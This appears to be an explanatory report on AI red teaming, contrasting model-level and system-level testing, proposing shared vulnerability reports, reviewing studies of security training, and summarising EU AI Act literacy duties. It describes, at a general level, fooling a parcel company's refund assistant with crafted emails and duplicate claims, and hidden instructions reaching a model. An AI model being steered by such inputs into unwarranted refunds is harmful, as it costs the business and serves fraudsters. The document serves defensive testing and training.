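Red teaming began as a way to question plans. The name comes from war games, in which red stood for the enemy. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up red teams to challenge assumptions that everyone else accepted. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies still search for flaws but have largely stopped questioning plans, and that they test models without paying enough attention to the people and software around them.

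They propose red teaming at two levels. Model red teaming looks for a model's limits and unexpected behaviour. System red teaming covers every stage from inception to retirement and includes managers, lawyers and specialists in the field where the system will be used. Findings at each level should inform the other. If a model test shows that politely worded emails get past the parcel company's filter, the company should reconsider whether an email may lead to a refund at all. If the company starts accepting claims by email, the testers should add hostile emails to the model tests.

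The map supports their criticism. Seven of the ten weaknesses it shows lie outside the model, in tools, web pages, logs, documents and company procedures. Testing the model alone would miss all seven.

Bullwinkel and colleagues largely agree, and their team at Microsoft tests whole products as well as models. The criticism therefore applies less to Microsoft than to public exercises that give participants only a chat window. Still, the team mostly describes testing existing products, while Majumdar and colleagues also want someone to ask whether the company should build the product.

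They also want organisations to share what they find, because a flaw in one model may affect many products and other models. They suggest a centre that would send standardised reports to the organisations concerned. A company could subscribe to reports about the model it uses. If another company discovered an email wording that reliably fooled the parcel assistant's model, the parcel company could test its assistant against that wording before a fraudster used it.

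System red teaming takes more time and needs cooperation between departments that may rarely meet. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI, since models don't always behave the same way twice. They haven't tested whether companies that adopt their proposal build safer systems.

### Prompts as a way in

A prompt exercise is still a good first lesson. Participants don't need to program, they see results within minutes, and they practise attacks that criminals could use. The exercise also gives them a concrete failure to trace back through the lifecycle.

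The parcel company could give support staff a copy of the assistant connected to a fake payment system and ask them to obtain a refund they don't deserve. Suppose an employee succeeds by claiming twice for the same vase. The group would then arrive at the third row of the map by working out that the weakness came from the design of the refund tool, that the harm would occur when the software acted on the response, and that the payments engineer could fix it.

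The organiser could then hand out the system prompt, a diagram of the tools and a list of who can change what. Participants could use these to look for weaknesses that no chat message would reveal. If the exercise ended with the successful prompt instead, staff might conclude that the company only needed to block that wording.

### Is there evidence that training improves practice?

No published trial seems to have tested whether drawing lifecycle maps or joining red-teaming exercises leads people to build safer AI systems. Studies of programmers provide some indirect evidence, which isn't very encouraging.

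*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) compared the security of code written by 138 developers, who used no AI assistant, a free one or a paid one. Developers with security experience, such as courses, certificates or relevant jobs, did no better on average than the others. Individual scores ranged from 0 to 5. Without AI, the two groups averaged 1.81 and 1.80. With the paid assistant, the experienced group averaged 2.00 and the inexperienced group 2.68.

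That difference doesn't show that training makes people careless. Across all three conditions, the link between experience and lower scores narrowly missed statistical significance. The study also combined courses with jobs and personal projects, so it can't isolate the effect of a course. The developers with experience may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to security.

A smaller study, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), observed developers working with AI tools. Only two noticed security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. They differed in seniority, and only one had entered the profession before AI tools were common. Specific security knowledge and a habit of asking the AI about security seemed to matter more than years of experience. With only two such developers, this is more a suggestion for future research than a finding.

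*Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026) comes closest of the three to a test of teaching. An AI system called InjectEd inserted realistic flaws into students' own code to teach them about security. Among 71 students, confusion fell significantly. Measures of learning also improved, but by too little to rule out chance, though the researchers note that a small study can miss a real effect. Some students called the flaws "eye-opening", but that doesn't show they will write safer code a year later.

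A better test would randomly assign teams either to draw a map or to use an ordinary checklist. Outside testers who didn't know which method each team had used could then count the weaknesses in the finished systems.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has required companies to address their staff's knowledge of AI since 2 February 2025, but the duty is now weaker. The original Article 4, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025), required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they could. The Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the Act's high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

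*AI literacy*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), quotes the current wording. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider what their staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect.

If the parcel company operates in the EU, the duty covers its support staff and any contractors who operate the assistant on its behalf. The training they need depends on their role. An employee who approves refunds should know that the assistant's summary can be wrong, while the developer needs to understand how hidden instructions reach the model. The law requires no certificate, so the company can comply without anyone taking the SecAI+ exam.

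The Bundesnetzagentur advises companies to keep a record of their AI literacy measures, including their content, length and participants. It warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. Its guidance starts with identifying who uses which systems, for what purpose and with what risks. The parcel company's map covers part of this, but the only people it lists are those who can fix each weakness. The company would also have to list the people who use the assistant every day, such as the employees who approve its refunds.
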